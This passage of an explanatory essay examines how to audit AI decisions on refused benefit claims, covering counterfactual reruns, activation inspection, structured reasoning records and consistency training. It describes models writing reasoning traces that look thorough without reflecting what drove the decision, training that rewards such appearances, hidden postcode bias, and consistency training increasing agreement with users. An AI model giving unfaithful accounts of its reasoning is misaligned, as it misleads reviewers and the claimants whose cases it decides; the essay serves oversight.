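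Detecting effects this small takes many runs. If a claim has a 92% refusal rate, an investigator needs nearly 900 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 percentage points. Arcuschin and colleagues used up to 2,500 loan applications and tightened their significance threshold to account for the number of facts they tested.

The search can only test facts that a person or a model suggests. Rewriting a case can also change more than one thing, and a quality check removed 42% of the suggested facts for this reason. When the researchers gave a model secret biases, the method found 85% of them. That is a good result for a screening tool, but a system that passes the test could still have hidden biases.

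Asking the model what would have changed its answer is quicker but less reliable. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a study by Mayne and others in which the changes models suggested were often too large or too small.

If the model is downloadable, the investigator can also inspect its activations. Karvonen and Marks, whose résumé data Arcuschin and colleagues reused, found that a model's internal representations of race and gender help cause biased hiring decisions. For the refused claim, the investigator would have to weaken the model's representation of the neighbourhood and see whether it refused fewer claims. Normally only the developer can do this with a closed model, so the office or a regulator would need a right to demand it. A tribunal would also rely heavily on experts to interpret the results, whereas anyone can understand a comparison of 92 refusals with 40.

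### Records that look right

Any of these safeguards can improve the records without improving the decisions. American doctors had a financial reason to write longer notes, and observers could confirm only part of what the notes described. A developer can put much stronger pressure on a model by scoring thousands of its traces and training it to write more like the highest-scoring ones.

Puduppully and colleagues note that rewarding only correct answers doesn't ensure a valid trace. But if training rewarded a trace for looking thorough, a model could learn to write "I have considered the claimant's circumstances" and score well whether or not those circumstances affected the decision. More generally, training a model to keep its trace clean can make the trace less informative.

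When the office chooses between two systems, it should give more weight to how their decisions change when the facts change than to how careful their reasoning traces sound.

### Structured reasoning records

Several proposals from 2026 would replace or supplement free-flowing traces with records structured more like forms. Chang and Chang propose a record with separate fields for the claim, evidence, objections, anything missing and the verdict. Their example is the argument that pupils who take music lessons do better at maths, so schools should fund music to raise maths scores. Their procedure separates the observed pattern, the claim that music causes the improvement and the recommendation to fund it, then tests each by its own standard. The pattern may be real even if the data can't support the causal claim.

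For the refused benefit claim, a form could have separate fields for "she missed the interview" and "she had no good excuse", with the evidence for each beside it. If the second field had no evidence, a reviewer could see at once that nobody had asked about the hospital. This is an advantage over ordinary notes, which don't reliably show what the decider left out.

Chang and Chang also propose two tests. A stranger should be able to reach the same verdict from the record alone, and the verdict should change when someone removes the decisive evidence. A neat rationalization would easily pass the first test, but the second is harder to pass, particularly if the tester reruns the model itself on a file without that evidence.

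The paper acknowledges that its automatic checks verify "field consistency, not field truth", so a model could invent evidence and still pass. It reports no performance results yet, but it does state in advance what would count against the design, including a finding that an agent using the records does no better than an identical agent without them.

Seck has tested a related system on only 11 appeals against health insurers' refusals to approve treatment. The system splits a decision into steps, such as gathering evidence and challenging a conclusion. When it chooses its own next step, it logs the choice and the reason before the step runs. It decided ten appeals correctly, compared with six and five for two simpler systems. The simpler systems each made five or six errors that would have taken effect without human review, while Seck's made none.

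Seck both built and tested the system, and the results concern the quality of the decisions, not whether the logged reasons caused them. Logging a reason before each step shows when it was written, but a model still wrote it.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *From Consumption to Reflection*, instead propose recording the assumptions and conflicts that arise while a person and a model work together. When an official must sign decisions that a model drafts, this record may be more useful than a longer trace, because it could show whether the official ever questioned the draft.

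### Holding the system to a false reason

Nguyen and colleagues see more value in unfaithful reasons. They argue that accountability has always depended on the explanations people give to reviewers, because reviewers can't observe the underlying thinking. They consider even a model's post hoc justification useful, since it reveals which norms the model prioritizes and can help auditors trace harmful behaviour to the training data.

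This argument has some merit. If the office says it refused the claim because of a missed interview, the claimant can ask whether it refuses everyone who misses one. In the reruns, the model refused 92 claims with her postcode and 40 with another, although all of them recorded a missed interview. The office can't defend that difference with the reason it gave, so she can use the reason against the office even though it explained almost nothing about her refusal.

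A stated reason constrains a person's later decisions partly because the person remembers it and wants to appear consistent. When a model decides each case without knowledge of earlier ones, someone has to turn the reason it gave for one decision into a standard and check later decisions against it.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest building such checks into training. Developers usually score a model's answers one at a time, which can hide inconsistencies between them. Pres and colleagues would score related answers together, including the model's descriptions of its own behaviour. Training could then change the descriptions to match the behaviour, which would make the model's reasons more accurate. It could instead change the behaviour to match the descriptions, which would turn the reasons into commitments.

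Which is better depends on the reason. If the model's stated reason shows that it favours some postcodes, the office should want it to stop, not to favour them more consistently. A model that refused everyone who missed an interview, including people in hospital, would be consistent but unfair. Pres and colleagues also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users.

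Even if retraining works, it changes only future decisions. The office would still have to reopen the March claim, because the old model refused it.
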